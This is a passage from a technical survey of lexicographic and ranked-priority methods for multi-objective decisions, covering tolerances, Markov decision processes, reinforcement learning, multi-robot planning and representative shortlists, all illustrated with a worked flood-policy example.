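The simulation favours centroid weights because it draws the true weights evenly from all those that fit the ranking. The centroid is the average of those weights, so no other rule could achieve a higher average value. Sarabando and Dias justify the even draw by arguing that a ranking gives no reason to consider some of these weights more likely than others. But not knowing people's weights is not evidence that they are spread evenly. If most people who rank ten objectives would give them fairly similar weights, centroid weights will do worse, because they give the top objective 29 times the weight of the bottom one.

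The random scores are also independent, whereas the objectives in real shortlists usually conflict. In the flood table, P4 is the best policy for 59% of ordered weights, so centroid weights have a lower hit rate there than in the simulations. If P3 is kept as well, the shortlist includes the best policy for 79% of ordered weights, and adding P6 raises this to 99%.

Hit rates don't show how far a policy falls short when it isn't the best, which can matter more than how often it does. The largest gap between a policy and its best rival always occurs at one of the three corner weightings, so it is easy to calculate. P4 is 5 points behind at the first corner, 2.5 at the second and 1.7 at the third. P4 may not be the best policy, but choosing it loses at most 5 points whatever the council's ordered weights are. Choosing P1 could lose 25 points, and choosing P8 could lose 35.

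Sarabando and Dias turn this idea into two filters with a tolerance. The stricter one keeps a policy only if no rival can outscore it by more than the tolerance under any ordered weights. With a tolerance of 5 points, only P4 passes. The other filter removes a policy if some rival can outscore it by more than the tolerance but the policy can never outscore that rival by more than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 points, this leaves P3, P4 and P6, which together win 99% of the random draws. Like the tolerances on single objectives, this filter can produce cycles, and in rare cases it removes every option.

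In the simulations, a tolerance of 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale worked reasonably well for both filters. The stricter filter returned one or two options in 17% to 44% of cases, depending on problem size, and these included the best option more than 90% of the time. However, it often returned nothing. The looser filter nearly always removed more than three quarters of the options and, with one exception, kept the best option in over 90% of cases for every problem size. Sarabando and Dias therefore recommend trying the stricter filter first and using the looser one if nothing passes.

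### Saying how much more important

A statement such as "safety matters at least twice as much as savings" is more precise than a bare ranking but less precise than exact weights. Ahmadi and Foroutannia trace two theories of this kind. Vladimir Noghin defined coefficients for the relative importance of objectives, and of groups of objectives. Vladislav Podinovski extended the statement that one criterion is more important than another to say that it is $n$ times more important, and used the decision maker's answers to build a matrix of their preferences.

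The matrix turns the old objectives into new ones. Ahmadi and Foroutannia show that filtering by the stated preferences gives the same result as ordinary Pareto dominance on the new objectives. The partial-sum test is a special case, in which the matrix replaces safety, savings and habitat with their running totals:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} v_1 \\ v_2 \\ v_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} v_1 \\ v_1 + v_2 \\ v_1 + v_2 + v_3 \end{pmatrix}$$

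If the council says that safety weighs at least twice as much as savings, and savings at least twice as much as habitat, the new objectives are $v_1$, $2v_1 + v_2$ and $4v_1 + 2v_2 + v_3$. P4 scores 90, 250 and 555, which beats P6 (80, 245 and 540) and P8 (60, 185 and 465) on all three, so only P1 to P4 remain.

A council without a complete ranking can also remove some policies by stating a single trade-off. Suppose it would give up two points of savings for one point of safety. The engineers replace savings with $2v_1 + v_2$ and leave safety and habitat as they are. P4 then dominates P6 and P7, and the other six efficient policies stay. This assumes that the same rate applies to large and small trades and at every level of safety.

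The result can be very sensitive to the stated rate. Ahmadi and Foroutannia give an example with two costs that must add up to at least 1, so on the frontier each unit saved on one cost adds a unit to the other. Let $\alpha$ be the number of units of the second cost that the decision maker would accept to save one unit of the first. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the statement removes nothing from the frontier. If it is above 1, only the point where the first cost is zero remains. A decision maker who is unsure whether $\alpha$ is 0.9 or 1.1 therefore doesn't know whether to keep the whole frontier or a single point.

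The paper gives two techniques for shortening the list further. One is to apply the same matrix repeatedly, which can remove more policies but never adds any. Applying the running totals twice to the flood table leaves P1 to P4. But the second application also assumes that $w_2 \ge 2w_3$ and that the gap between $w_1$ and $w_2$ is at least as large as the gap between $w_2$ and $w_3$. The council's ranking implies neither condition. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 follow the ranking but violate the first condition, because 0.3 is less than twice 0.2.

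## Policies that act step by step

A flood policy can be a rule that a warden applies every week, such as when to open a sluice. Its scores then depend on a long series of actions and on how the river responds to them. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, such as river levels, and a set of actions in each state. Each action brings an immediate reward, or one reward per objective if there are several, and leads to a next state with known probabilities.

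A policy $\pi$ selects an action in every state. Its score on objective $i$, starting from state $s$, is its expected total reward:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_i(0) + \gamma\, r_i(1) + \gamma^2\, r_i(2) + \dots \right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With weekly steps and $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward next week is worth 95% of the same reward today, and one point every week forever adds up to $1/(1-0.95) = 20$ points.

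In principle, the engineers could put these totals in a table and filter it like the one for the nine flood policies. But with 20 river levels and three actions at each, there are $3^{20}$ policies, or about 3.5 billion.

### Filtering actions instead of policies

Engineers therefore often apply the ranking to actions, one state at a time. They compare actions by their Q-values, which combine the immediate reward with the discounted value of what follows:

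$$Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i(s')$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $V_i(s')$ is the best total achievable from $s'$ using only the actions still allowed.

Under strict priority, filtering actions gives the same result as filtering whole policies. A policy achieves the highest possible safety total from every state exactly when it takes an action with the highest safety Q-value in every state. Deleting all other actions therefore removes exactly the policies that fall short on safety. This leaves a smaller decision process, so the engineers can repeat the step for savings and then for habitat.

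Weekly inspections of the flood wall are a small example. The problem has only one state, and the warden has the same three options every week.

| Inspection | Safety per week | Savings per week | Total safety | Total savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 10 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| By drone | 10 | 2 | 200 | 40 |
| Spot check | 9 | 5 | 180 | 100 |

The totals assume that the warden makes the same choice every week. When safety is the top objective, strict priority rules out the spot check and then ranks the drone highest, whether the engineers compare weekly actions or total scores.

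Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this works in every finite decision process with discount factors below 1. They conclude that a single deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, is best from every starting state. In their example, an agent with four steps left gives up a high reward on its right because going left is safer. From another state, where both directions are equally safe, it goes right and collects the reward.

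A finite process has finitely many deterministic policies, so steep enough weights can reproduce a fixed strict order here too, as they did in the flood table. No single score can represent a strict order for a vehicle that moves through continuous space. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) approximates the strict-priority path for such a vehicle, with a bounded error, when there are two objectives.

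### How a tolerance accumulates

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) added tolerances to this method. In each state, the algorithm keeps every action whose Q-value on the first objective is within $\eta$ of the best. It then compares the remaining actions on the second objective, and so on.

A policy can lose up to $\eta$ this week, another $\eta$ next week and so on, so its total loss on that objective can reach

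$$\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

At a discount factor of 0.95, a tolerance of 1 point per step can therefore lower the total by 20 points. In the inspection example, a weekly tolerance of 1 point keeps the spot check as an option. The spot check is then chosen for its higher savings, and total safety falls from 200 to 180.

To limit the total loss to $\delta$, Wray and colleagues set $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$. If the town will accept a total loss of 5 points and the discount factor is 0.95, the tolerance per step is 0.25. This is safe but very cautious, because it guards against a policy that loses the full 0.25 at every step. The filter rejects a repair that lowers safety by 3 points once and has no later effect, even though that loss is well within the town's limit. The problem gets worse as the discount factor approaches 1, and at 0.99 the tolerance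 per step is only 0.05.

Tercan and Prabhu think slacks chosen this way are generally too tight to express what users want. They cite a finding by Pineda and colleagues that looser slacks lose the guarantee but can still produce useful policies.

Wray and colleagues tested the method on route planning for a car that can drive itself on main roads. At each junction, the policy chooses a road and, where possible, whether to switch on self-driving. An attentive driver becomes tired with a probability of 0.1. The first objective is to minimise travel time while the driver is attentive and to avoid manual driving once the driver is tired. A tolerance of 10 seconds on the expected travel time lets the policy choose roads that allow self-driving. On a map of part of Boston, the policy sent attentive drivers along a more direct route and tired drivers along a longer one where the car could drive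 itself. For New York, the largest of ten city maps, the computation took about four and a half hours on an ordinary processor, slightly longer than with a weighted sum. On a graphics processor, it took about nine minutes.

### When the ranking changes with the state

The driving example ranks the objectives differently depending on whether the driver is tired. The proof that the algorithm converges must then also assume that the group of states with the largest error settles first and stays fixed. Wray and colleagues also show that no set of weights can reproduce some of these policies. In their example, one pair of states requires a weight of exactly 1/3 on the first reward and another pair requires exactly 2/3.

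They prove that the resulting policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each group of states is a player, meaning that no group can do better by changing only its own actions. The policy can still be inefficient. Suppose the town puts safety first in winter and habitat first in summer. In winter it can gain 1 point of safety or 3 points of habitat, and in summer 1 point of habitat or 3 points of safety. If the town follows its ranking in both seasons, it gains 1 point of each per year, while if it takes the other option both times, it gains 3 points of each. A ranking that changes with the state can therefore select a dominated policy, which a fixed strict order never does.

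### Tolerances on the total, and policies that randomise

The alternative is to apply the tolerance to the policy's total score. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) does this for problems in which an agent has to reach a goal at low expected cost. It applies the sequential algorithm, with its tolerances, to the expected total costs.

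Each step is a linear program whose variables are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Expected total costs are linear in these variables, so a limit on a total adds one linear constraint.

The best policy may have to randomise. In Miura and colleagues' example, one route has costs of 0 and 1, another has costs of 1 and 0, and the tolerance on the first cost is 0.3. The only deterministic policy within the tolerance always takes the first route, so its second cost is 1. A policy that takes the second route 30% of the time has expected costs of 0.3 and 0.7. In the inspection example, with a total tolerance of 5, the warden can do a spot check in a random 25% of weeks and use the drone in the rest. Total safety is then 195 and total savings are 55, compared with 200 and 40 if the filter deletes the spot check.

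Restricting the search to deterministic policies makes the problem harder. Pineda and colleagues showed in 2015 that finding the best deterministic policy within a tolerance is NP-hard, whereas a linear program takes polynomial time. Miura and colleagues note that a deterministic policy may still be worth the effort when people need to understand it.

They also cite a proof that filtering actions state by state can give results arbitrarily worse than the optimum. Their own experiments show a smaller difference. In a search-and-rescue problem, the results of state-by-state filtering jumped as the tolerance changed, while the optimal policies moved smoothly between rescue time and fuel use. On simulated racetracks, both methods scored similarly on each objective, but state-by-state filtering fluctuated more on two of the three tracks.

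The linear programs can be very large. On five-by-five rescue grids, some with about 89 million states, the standard program solved no instances within an hour. A search that expands only the necessary states solved more than half of the 30 instances in every setting, and generated only a few thousand states in most of them.

Randomising also fills gaps in the Pareto frontier. If the mining firm from the first section splits its days equally between the two specialised sites, it averages (5, 5), which dominates the mixed site's (4, 4). In the flood table, a safety tolerance of 10 selects P4, with a savings score of 70. Choosing P4 or P6 with equal probability gives an average safety score of 85, which is within the tolerance, and raises average savings to 77.5.

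Once all mixtures are available, the frontier of expected scores never curves inward, so every efficient mixture has the highest weighted sum for some weights. Weights still can't single out one mixture of P4 and P6, for example, because with 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on savings, both policies and every mixture of them score 82.

Whether a mixture is a realistic option depends on how often the decision is repeated. A warden who inspects a wall every week will get close to the mixture's average score. A town that tosses a coin once and then builds a flood wall will get either P4 or P6. The tolerance of 10 points limits only the average score, so the town could end up with P6, which is 15 points below the safest policy.

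### What constrained problems lose

A common alternative to ranking is the constrained Markov decision process, which optimises one objective subject to fixed limits on the expected totals of the others. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that the best policy in a constrained process may have to randomise, and that there may be no single policy that is best from every starting state. They note that neither problem arises in ordinary decision processes or under strict priority.

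A risk limit illustrates the second loss. Suppose a commuter accepts an expected risk of up to 0.3 points per trip, and a shortcut adds 1 point. If the rest of the trip is free of risk, the commuter can take the shortcut on 30% of days. A commuter who starts across town, and takes on 0.2 points of expected risk before reaching the shortcut, can use it on only 10% of days. Both reach the same junction and have the same options, but the best policy there depends on where the trip began.

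Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the axioms behind expected utility. Strict priority violates only continuity, but constrained problems also violate independence. Without independence, whether the commuter can accept a gamble on the shortcut depends on the other risks that come with it.

Only strict priority has this advantage. A tolerance on a total is a constraint whose limit is calculated from the best available score, so it brings back randomisation and dependence on the starting state. A fixed limit may be impossible to meet, but the policy with the best score always meets a tolerance. Miura and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists whenever some policy is certain to reach the goal and failing to reach it has an infinite first cost.

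### Learning a strict order by trial

So far, the engineers have known the probabilities, but in reinforcement learning an agent has to learn from experience. A standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of every Q-value. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) describe an agent in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that keeps a separate set of estimates for each reward. In each state, the agent filters actions as Wray and colleagues' algorithm does, with a small tolerance $\tau$. The tolerance absorbs errors, because estimates from random experience rarely tie exactly.

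Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent converges to the strict-priority policy if it keeps trying every action in every state, its learning rates shrink suitably, and $\tau$ is smaller than every difference between the true Q-values of two actions. Nobody knows these differences in advance. The condition on $\tau$ also has to exclude actions with equal values, because an exact tie would leave no permissible tolerance. For any other $\tau$, they guarantee that the final loss on each of the top two rewards is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, the same accumulated tolerance as before.

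They also developed versions that adjust the policy directly, and compared all of them with three methods for constrained problems. Each task had a safety cost, which was ranked first, and a reward. On a grid with unsafe squares, the Q-learning version was the safest method but earned no reward. Two of the versions that adjust the policy directly earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the constrained methods.

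In the third task, an agent had to drive a car through a busy junction. Every method caused about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agent makes progress on the second objective when the first is too hard. The result is worrying for a car, because a strict order guarantees priority for safety only if the agent can learn to be safe. The algorithms also don't guarantee safety during training.

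A ranking can miss something the designer wanted even when learning succeeds. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) ranks an agent's actions first by expected violations of norms, then by how far the agent fails to comply with norms it has overridden, and last by reward. This ranking prevents simple ways of dodging the norms but can't handle cases where a second, fully compliant route to the goal exists. The paper therefore adds two more objectives above reward.

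### Why a target depends on the past

Targets cause a different problem, because the right action can depend on the points already earned. Suppose two towns each want a total of 10 points of safety and then as much habitat as possible. By midsummer, one has 10 points of safety and the other has 4. Each can now either raise a bank, for 6 points of safety, or plant reeds, for 5 points of habitat. The first town should plant reeds and the second should raise the bank. Since the river and the options are the same for both towns, a rule that uses only the current state cannot choose the right action for both.

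One remedy is to make the total so far part of the state. If safety totals can be any whole number from 0 to 100, this turns 20 river levels into 2,020 states. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses the same remedy for journeys whose first objective is the highest cost of any single step. Its algorithm has to keep the highest cost so far in the state, even while it optimises lower-ranked objectives that add up over the steps.

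In 1998, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed a version of Q-learning that caps each Q-value at its target. Vamplew and colleagues later showed that this method can fail when the capped objective gives rewards along the way, because it ignores rewards already received.

Tercan and Prabhu found that it can also fail when the only reward for the first objective comes at the end. Their agent's first objective is to reach a goal in a maze, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. With discounting, only the final step into the goal has the full value, so every earlier action falls short of the target. The agent then tries only to reach the goal faster and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal within reach meets the target, so the agent can put off reaching the goal forever.

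Tercan and Prabhu avoid Q-values by adjusting the policy directly. Their method raises the highest-ranked objective that is still below its target and rejects changes that would endanger the objectives ranked above it. In one maze, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time when avoiding bad tiles was ranked first, but only 4 of 10 did when reaching the goal was ranked first. The method can solve problems that the older method cannot, but not reliably.

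### Learning with projected gradients

The most direct successor to this work is Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*. Like Tercan and Prabhu, they use gradients. The gradient $g_i$ is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that objective $i$ improves fastest. Their method looks for an update $d$ that is as close as possible to the gradient of the lowest-ranked objective, $g_m$, without making any objective worse:

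$$\min_d\ \lVert d - g_m \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i \cdot d \ge 0 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

Sometimes no nonzero update satisfies these conditions, so the method drops the lowest-ranked objective and tries again. It also picks a random number $N$ before each update and considers only the top $N$ objectives, so that every rank gets a share of the training.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on a square map with an obstacle between the start and the goal. The objectives, in order, were to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle and reach the goal. The table shows average scores over ten runs of a million steps each. A score of 0 for the obstacle means the agent stayed out of it.

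| Method | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle | Reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu's method | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| A method from Skalse and colleagues | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG without random subsets | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG | 98 | 0 | 427 |

The other methods scored higher on the goal because their agents often cut through the obstacle. With two goals, only the full method completed every objective. Its agent earned more from whichever goal was ranked first. In one order it earned 587 from the first goal and 459 from the second, and with the ranking swapped it earned 591 from the new first goal and 426 from the other.

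If the ranking were applied strictly, the full method would come last in the table, because it scores 98 instead of 100 on the top objective. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing points to random exploration during training and count the objective as complete. This is reasonable, but it means they judge a strict-priority method by a looser standard than strict priority.

The same thing happens in their test with a simulated humanoid robot, whose objectives, in order of priority, are to stay upright, move forward and save energy. Over five runs, their method scored 108 for forward movement, against 62 for a standard method with default weights, and used less energy (16 against 27). But it scored lower on staying upright, the top objective (543 against 571). That difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but the result is still better evidence that the method finds a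 good balance than that it enforces a strict order.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. A student model writes an answer, and the method sends it to the specialist model for the highest-ranked objective on which the answer falls short. If that specialist's correction conflicts with a higher-ranked specialist, the method modifies the correction.

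### Planning for many robots

Strict priority saves a lot of computation when planners would otherwise have to compute the frontier. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian, 2025) presents a method for planning collision-free paths for teams of robots with ranked objectives. A warehouse, for example, might rank human safety first, delivery time second and energy use third.

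The algorithm LCBS plans a path for each robot separately and compares paths on the objectives in strict order of priority. If two robots would collide, it creates two versions of the plan, each barring a different one of them from that place at that time. It replans the barred robot's path in each version and continues with the version whose objective totals rank best. The first plan without a collision is the best under that order, so it lies on the Pareto frontier.

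Rustagi and colleagues compared LCBS with five methods that approximate the frontier, using ten standard maps and a two-minute limit. With three objectives, LCBS solved some cases with 35 robots, while the other methods failed beyond 25. With four objectives, only LCBS solved any cases. Given five minutes, it handled up to ten objectives. In the cases they checked that every method had solved, LCBS's plan had the same total costs as the best of the other methods' plans under the same ranking of objectives.

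The comparison favours LCBS because the other methods were built to find trade-offs, but the test gave credit for a single plan. A warehouse manager who is unsure of the ranking would still want to see those trade-offs.

In traffic, each vehicle has its own ranking, and the best route for one depends on what the others do. In *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference*, de las Heras Molins, Roy-Almonacid and colleagues (2025) look for an equilibrium, in which no player can do better under its own ranking by changing only its own path. In their example, an ambulance has to pass two cars. On a highway, where there are no pedestrians, the cars would rather leave their lane than brake hard, so one of them briefly leaves the road. In a town, they rank staying on the road higher, and the ambulance overtakes in the opposite lane. In their method, each player in turn plans its best response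 to the others' latest plans. In a simpler scenario with two ranked objectives per player, one round took 0.36 seconds, while solving for all players at once took 44.5 seconds. With three objectives, the times were 0.32 seconds and almost 45 minutes. In some cases the plans never settle, so the method stops after a fixed number of rounds and may return plans that are not an equilibrium.

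## When the remaining set is still informative

A council wants the policies that remain after it ranks its objectives to include the one it would choose after studying the whole frontier. It may also want to see what it would give up with each choice, so that it can explain its decision or change its mind. It can't see this from a single policy, even if that policy is the right choice. P4 is the best policy for weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but a council that sees only P4 doesn't learn that P3 is 4 points safer, or that P8 would add 40 points of habitat.

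Osika, Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, argue that people learn more from a set of solutions than from the one with the best combined score, because they can compare the solutions on the things they care about. They also cite research suggesting that people often work out their preferences only when they face the choice. One of their examples is a plan for releasing water from four reservoirs on the Nile, where Ethiopia wants hydropower and Egypt and Sudan fear shortages. A single plan would give the three countries nothing to negotiate over. But with five objectives the set can contain hundreds of solutions, so someone still has to shorten it.

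### When strict priority finds the best policy

Strict priority is most reliable when every score is a yes or a no. Suppose a yes is worth 4 points for safety, 2 for savings and 1 for habitat. A policy with a yes only for safety gets 4 points, and one with a yes for both of the others gets 3. The lower objectives can never make up for a no higher up, so strict priority and the weighted sum rank all policies the same way. For yes-or-no scores, this happens whenever each weight exceeds the sum of the weights below it:

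$$w_k > w_{k+1} + \dots + w_m$$

Weights of this kind are *noncompensatory*. The council's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 narrowly miss the condition, because 0.5 equals 0.3 + 0.2 rather than exceeding it. With yes-or-no scores, strict priority would therefore still find a policy with the highest weighted sum. With the flood scores, the same weights put P1 last, because a 1-point difference on safety can come with a much larger difference on savings.

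Cumulative dominance, the partial-sum test for ordered weights, doesn't require steep weights. Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth prove in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice* (2005) that if some policy cumulatively dominates all its rivals, strict priority always chooses such a policy. With three yes-or-no objectives, the test can't rank a policy that meets only the top objective against one that meets only the other two, but it settles every other comparison.

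Baucells and colleagues also limit the loss when no policy leads all the way. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let $r$ be the largest number of steps through which a single policy has the highest running total every time. For any ordered weights, the strict-priority winner falls short of the best weighted sum by at most

$$\frac{m - r}{m}$$

The winner is one of the policies that lead through step $r$, so another policy can overtake it only on the remaining $m - r$ objectives. Those objectives have the smallest weights, which add up to at most $(m - r)/m$ of the total.

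With yes-or-no scores, some policy always leads for at least two steps, so with three objectives the loss can't exceed one third. In the flood table, P1 and P2 lead on safety, but P6 has the highest total for safety and savings. So $r$ is 1 and the limit on the loss is two thirds, or about 67 points on the 0-to-100 scale, though P1's actual worst-case loss is 25 points.

### How often priority rules succeed in data

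Baucells and colleagues calculated how often cumulative dominance occurs among up to ten options with up to ten random yes-or-no attributes. As they added attributes, the chance that one option cumulatively dominates all the others fell slowly, while the chance of ordinary dominance usually fell quickly. The chance of cumulative dominance was close to 1 when each attribute had an 80% chance of being a yes, or when options that were good on one attribute tended to be good on the others.

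Hogarth and Karelaia (2005), in *Simple Models for Multiattribute Choice with Many Alternatives*, found strict priority highly effective for yes-or-no attributes when the true preferences are a weighted sum. When the lower-ranked attributes could easily make up for the higher-ranked ones, counting the yeses and using priority only to break ties worked better. They stress that their conclusions depend on the attributes being yes-or-no.

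In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek compared two ways of predicting which of two objects has the higher value on an unknown quantity, such as which of two houses will bring the better return. One was a fitted weighted sum of 3 to 21 attributes, and the other gave strict priority to the same attributes in order of weight. Şimşek tested both on 51 real datasets from fields such as medicine, sport and transport, once with the original numbers and once with each numeric attribute split at its median into high and low.

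| Average over 51 datasets | Original numbers | High or low only |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with ordinary dominance or a full tie | 25% | 51% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance or a full tie | 58% | 87% |
| Pairs on which strict priority and the weighted sum agree | 83% | 93% |
| Accuracy of strict priority as a share of the weighted sum's | 93.5% | 97.6% |

Noncompensatory weights were much rarer than agreement, appearing on average in only 17% of the models fitted to the high-or-low data. Şimşek also cites Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage, who had earlier found them in at least 3 of 20 datasets. So strict priority usually agreed with the weighted sum because of how the objects differed, not because the weights were steep.

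These figures are too optimistic for a Pareto frontier. A quarter of the pairs in the original data involve dominance or a full tie, which strict priority can't rank incorrectly, but a frontier has no dominated members. Without those pairs, the averages imply roughly 77% agreement. Objectives on a frontier also tend to conflict, and Baucells and colleagues left negatively correlated attributes to later work. In the flood table, strict priority agrees with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on only 12 of the 28 pairs of efficient policies, which is worse than chance.

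The ranking used for strict priority in these datasets was also a good one, because Şimşek ordered the attributes by their fitted weights after putting them all on a common scale. A council that ranks objectives by name, without looking at their scales, does not have this advantage.

### What coarser scores hide

Coarse scores help strict priority by creating ties, which let the lower-ranked objectives affect the choice. Suppose the engineers call a score good if it reaches the median of its column, which is 88 for safety, 65 for savings and 50 for habitat. P4 is then the only policy that is good on all three objectives, so strict priority chooses it.

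The same step makes P1 and P3 identical, although P3 saves 40 points more. It also makes P6 and P8 identical, although they differ by 20 points on safety and 45 on habitat. The result also depends on the cut-offs. If a good safety score had to be at least 91, P4 would fail on safety and P2 would win, because P2 is the only one of the three remaining policies with a good habitat score.

In Şimşek's results, splitting the attributes at the median lowered the average accuracy of the weighted sum from 79% to 74%. Combining these averages with the last row of the table shows that strict priority was roughly 74% accurate on the original numbers and 72% on the split ones. The gap between the two methods narrowed because the weighted sum lost more accuracy than strict priority did.

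### Measuring what a shortlist shows

The share of efficient policies that a shortlist keeps is the simplest measure of how much of the frontier it still shows. This share is a poor guide on its own, because five nearly identical policies show less of the frontier than two very different ones.

Another measure is the maximum regret, the most the council could lose by choosing from the shortlist instead of the whole frontier. If the maximum regret is small, the shortlist contains a nearly ideal choice, but it may still show very little about the trade-offs on the frontier.

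*Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* proposes a measure called directed coverage, which comes closer to what the council needs in order to see the trade-offs. For an omitted policy $a$ and a kept policy $s$, it adds up the points by which $a$ is better and ignores the points by which it is worse. Each omitted policy is then matched with the kept policy over which it gains least, and the largest of these gains is the score:

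$$\max_a\ \min_s\ \sum_i \max(a_i - s_i,\ 0)$$

If the shortlist contains only P1, for example, the worst omission is P8, which beats P1 by 45 points on savings and 65 on habitat. The shortlist therefore scores 110, and lower scores are better. This score combines points from different objectives, so the engineers must first agree on the scales, as with a weighted sum.

The table applies the three measures to several shortlists. The regret column covers all ordered weights for the ranking safety, savings, habitat.

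| How the council made the shortlist | Policies kept | Share of the frontier | Largest regret | Directed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | P1 | 1 of 8 | 25 | 110 |
| Safety tolerance of 5 | P4 | 1 of 8 | 5 | 40 |
| {Safety, savings} above habitat, weakened dominance | P1, P3, P4, P6, P7 | 5 of 8 | 1.7 | 40 |
| Partial-sum test | P1, P2, P3, P4, P6, P8 | 6 of 8 | 0 | 25 |
| Best three for directed coverage | P5, P6, P8 | 3 of 8 | 10.1 | 15 |

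P5, P6 and P8 together represent the frontier better than the other shortlists, but a council that puts safety first could lose twice as much by choosing from them as by taking P4. The priority group keeps five policies, four more than the tolerance does, but has the same directed coverage because all five do badly on habitat compared with P8. A ranking tends to leave this kind of gap because it often removes the policies that do best on the lowest-ranked objective.

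### Three ways to pick a representative few

*Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* compares directed coverage with two older measures, *uniformity* and *coverage*. Both older measures use the total distance between two policies, which counts gains and losses alike. Uniformity is the smallest distance between any two policies on the shortlist, and higher is better. Coverage is the largest distance from an omitted policy to the nearest one on the shortlist, and lower is better.

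For a shortlist of three, uniformity selects P7, P8 and either P1 or P2. These are exactly the policies that win under some strict order, so a method designed for variety and one designed for priority can both select policies at the extremes. Coverage selects P2, P6 and P8. None of the three measures includes P4 in its best shortlist.

Ordinary coverage doesn't account for which of two policies is better overall. If the only options score (100, 0) and (0, 1), either one covers the other equally well, because the distance is the same in both directions. Under directed coverage, (100, 0) is the better policy to show, because showing it alone leaves out a possible gain of 1 point, compared with 100 points if only (0, 1) is shown.

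The paper tests the measures against five axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires | Measures that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Improving a selected policy never removes it | Directed coverage |
| Split-proofness | Replacing a policy with two near-copies never changes the shortlist in substance | Uniformity |
| Extremism monotonicity | A selected policy with the highest or lowest score on an objective stays when that score becomes more extreme | Uniformity |
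| Standout consistency | A policy whose smallest lead over any rival exceeds any rival's lead over it is always selected | Directed coverage |
| Outlier consistency | A policy farther from all others than those others are from each other is always selected, if there is room for two | Coverage |

Breaking monotonicity can look absurd. If P7's habitat score rose from 35 to 49, a shortlist chosen for uniformity would include P6 instead of P7, because the improvement brings P7 closer to P8. The council would then no longer see the plan that residents had worked to improve.

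The other failures are easier to defend. A near-copy can be useful on a shortlist if it and the original represent policies on opposite sides of the pair. An outlier can be unusual but bad, and a council that wants good options may not need to see it. The axioms therefore help a council choose a measure that suits its purpose, but none of the measures satisfies all five.

Finding the best shortlist is easy with two objectives, because one score falls as the other rises along the frontier, so a program can work through the policies in order. The paper proves that with three objectives the problem is NP-hard for all three measures, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem becomes tractable if the scores are yes-or-no and the number of objectives is fixed. For example, three such objectives allow only eight different sets of scores, so a program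 can try every combination.

Although the problem is NP-hard, the paper finds exact answers for frontiers of up to 200 solutions. Its experiments used 13 standard test problems with two or three objectives, and six problems in which simulated agents perform a task with two objectives. Shortlists contained 5%, 10% or 25% of the frontier. On average, the shortlists that were best for uniformity or coverage did 50% to 155% worse on directed coverage than the best possible shortlist. Those chosen for directed coverage did 56% to 382% worse on ordinary coverage. The average total score of the selected solutions differed by only a few per cent, so the choice of measure mainly affects which options are shown and has little effect on how good they are.

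### Keeping the middle of the frontier

Another filter keeps policies that remain efficient when the council ignores some of its objectives. A policy is efficient of order $k$ if no other policy dominates it on any set of $k$ objectives. With three objectives, order 3 is ordinary efficiency, order 2 requires efficiency on every pair of objectives, and order 1 requires the best score on every objective. The lower the order a policy achieves, the stronger the case that it is a good compromise.

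This is nearly the opposite of strict priority. The tenth policy from earlier, with scores of 94, 89 and 94, lost under all six strict orders, but it is the only policy that is efficient of order 2. P7, for example, has the highest savings, but the tenth policy beats it when only safety and habitat are compared.

Like strict priority, the filter doesn't need a common scale, but it can easily remove everything. Without the tenth policy, no flood policy is efficient of order 2. Even P4 fails, because P2 beats it on safety and habitat. The filter also treats all objectives alike, so a council that cares mostly about safety could lose P1 and P2 and be left with a compromise it doesn't want.

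### When dominance removes the preferred option

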